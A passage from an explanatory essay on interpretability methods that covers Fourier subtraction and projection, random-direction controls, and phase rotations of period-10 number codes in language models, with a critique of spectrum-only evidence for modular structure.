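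$$h'_n = h_n - \frac{2}{N}\,\mathrm{Re}\!\left(H_k\, e^{2\pi i k n/N}\right).$$

This subtracts one wave, together with its mirror image at $N-k$, and leaves the mean and every other frequency unchanged. It requires the activations for all $N$ inputs, which are easy to collect for modular addition but often impossible to collect for running text. The common alternative is projection, which finds the plane of activation space in which the wave moves and replaces each activation's component in that plane with the mean. Projection works on any single input, but it also removes anything else that varies in the plane, including other frequencies. Damage after projection is therefore weaker evidence for a particular period than damage after subtraction.

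The opposite test keeps the chosen frequencies and discards the rest. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) applies it to models trained on modular addition and subtraction in artificial languages. The study recorded the MLP activation at the equals sign for every pair of numbers, took a two-dimensional Fourier transform, and kept only the mean and five components. The paper concludes from this and a second intervention that the five components are sufficient and necessary for the model's performance.

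Almost any large edit can damage a network, so the analyst needs a control edit of the same size. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a paper on switching a model's output language, describes a standard method, which is to draw random directions and scale each random edit to the length of the targeted one. In that model's 2,048-dimensional activation space, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with the target, so the control edit barely changes the feature under study.

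Random directions are a weak control when the edit is a removal, because most directions in a large space contain little of the activations' variation and removing them does little. Dai and Fan removed up to 32 random directions at a time without changing any of 20 answers. They therefore added a harder control, with random directions drawn from the space the activations move through as the count changes. For a spectral claim, the closest equivalent would be to remove another frequency with about the same power as the one being tested.

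Redundancy can hide a real effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points to networks in which several pathways can each produce the same behaviour, so that removing one changes nothing. Rangamani's recurrent network was an example, since it stayed accurate when he removed any one frequency but failed when he removed them together. The paper also warns of the reverse error, in which an edit activates a pathway the network doesn't normally use. An analyst should therefore remove frequencies both singly and in combination, and check that the edited activations stay close to those real inputs produce.

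### Rotating the phase

Rotating a periodic code is a more specific test than removing it, because it predicts which wrong answer the network should give. If the network represents a number's last digit by its position on a circle, adding $d$ to the digit corresponds to a turn of $2\pi d/10$. With $x$ and $y$ as the activation's coordinates in the plane of the circle, measured from its centre, the edit is

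$$\begin{pmatrix} x' \\ y' \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} \cos\frac{2\pi d}{10} & -\sin\frac{2\pi d}{10} \\ \sin\frac{2\pi d}{10} & \cos\frac{2\pi d}{10} \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x \\ y \end{pmatrix}.$$

For example, a turn of 108 degrees should change an answer of 42 to 45. The turn doesn't change the other coordinates or the power in the plane. An edit meant to change the answer by $d$ moves the activation by $2\rho\sin(\pi d/10)$, where $\rho$ is its distance from the centre. This is $0.62\rho$ for $d = 1$ and $2\rho$ for $d = 5$, so a random control has to match the size of the edit separately for each $d$.

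Dai and Fan ran this test on six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a string of identical items, and the model had to answer immediately with the exact count. Probes could read the period-10 code at the last layer tested in every model. Dai and Fan rotated this code at the final token of the prompt by amounts corresponding to $d = 1$ to 9. The answer changed in 0 to 6 of the 180 rotated cases per model, never as the rotation predicted and no more often than after rotations in a random plane. Removing the periodic directions changed none of the 20 test answers.

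A negative result of this kind is informative only if some other edit at the same place can change the answer. When the entire activation at the last layer was replaced with that of another prompt, every model produced the first token of the other prompt's answer in 20 out of 20 trials. Removing the directions that the output layer uses to score possible answers eliminated most or all of the 20 answers. The activation therefore contained the information needed for the answer, but the model didn't take it from the readable circle.

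A failed rotation would be much weaker evidence at earlier layers. In two of the models, the digit code was strongest at the third of the four layers tested, but even replacing the whole activation there didn't transfer the answer. Later layers apparently recompute the answer from the other tokens.

The result also covers only the final token. In another experiment, Dai and Fan shifted the middle-layer activations at all the item positions, along the main directions in which those activations vary with the count. In three of the six models, the answer moved by 0.20 to 0.52 for each item of shift, while random shifts of the same size mostly had little effect or moved the answer the opposite way. These three models therefore use a count stored across the items. But the edit changed several directions at once, so it doesn't show that a period-10 component matters there.

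A rotation can also fail if the later layers read the digit along directions other than those of the plane, which the analyst fits to make the digit easy to read. The code would then appear unused even though the model uses it. This explanation is less plausible here because the broader removals and replacements also point to a different set of directions, but a single failed rotation couldn't rule it out.

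Counting and addition may differ. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix had a strong effect on GPT-J's sums, and most of that effect came from the helix's circles. A language model may represent numbers on a circle wherever they appear but use the circle only for some tasks, so evidence that it uses the circle to add doesn't show that it also uses it to count.

### Do these results undermine earlier studies?

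Fu and colleagues say that inspecting Fourier spectra is an unreliable way to conclude that a model has learned modular structure. They are right, and their LSTM is a convincing counterexample. But they name two earlier studies, by Nanda and colleagues and by Zhou, Fu and colleagues, among those that drew the conclusion this way, which leaves out most of the evidence in those studies.

Both studies also ran ablations, which, unlike the probes in the later paper, test whether a model uses a feature. One limit of the ablations is that the filters in GPT-2-XL removed whole frequency bands, so the results don't show that period 10 in particular caused the effect.

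The theorem also has little relevance to Nanda and colleagues' network. It assumes that $T$ divides the number of inputs, but 113 is prime, so the only possible period above 1 is 113 itself, which puts every number in its own class. A wave with 14 cycles over 113 numbers doesn't divide them into residue classes. The network needs the wave's sine and cosine to add angles, and it can have both even when there are no groups of numbers to separate.

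The criticism applies to anyone who relies on the spectrum alone. The reverse caution applies to Fu and colleagues, because being able to read remainders from a model's embeddings doesn't by itself show that the model computes with them.

### Phase and order

No baseline or significance test can restore what a power spectrum discards. Compare two embeddings of the last digit, with $\theta = 2\pi n/10$:

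$$(\cos\theta,\ \cos\theta) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta).$$

The two embeddings have the same power at every frequency, and neither has any scatter within its classes. The first places the ten digits on a line, where 1 coincides with 9, 2 with 8, 3 with 7 and 4 with 6, so at most six of the ten can be classified correctly. The second places them around a circle, where a linear classifier can tell them all apart. The embeddings differ only in the phase of the second coordinate. Even the Fisher ratio would not reveal the problem, because it measures separation only along the single best direction, and both embeddings would score highly with a little noise added. An analyst can see the difference by keeping the complex coefficients for each coordinate.

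The lack of a natural order is harder to overcome. The theory of Karkada and colleagues starts by giving each word a coordinate, such as 4 for April or a latitude and longitude for Paris. Professions and first names have no such coordinate. Listing them alphabetically gives a spectrum, but its frequencies depend on the alphabetical order as much as on the model.

An analyst who tries several orders until a peak appears can create the peak through the choice of order. Twelve professions can be listed in about 479 million orders, and if the analyst picks one in which a unit's activations rise and then fall, most of that unit's variation will usually be at a single low frequency. The order must come from something other than the activations, as it did for multiplication modulo a prime, where it came from the successive powers of one number. Without such an order, the layer's frequency is undefined,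 but the analyst can still use probes and ablations to study what the layer represents.
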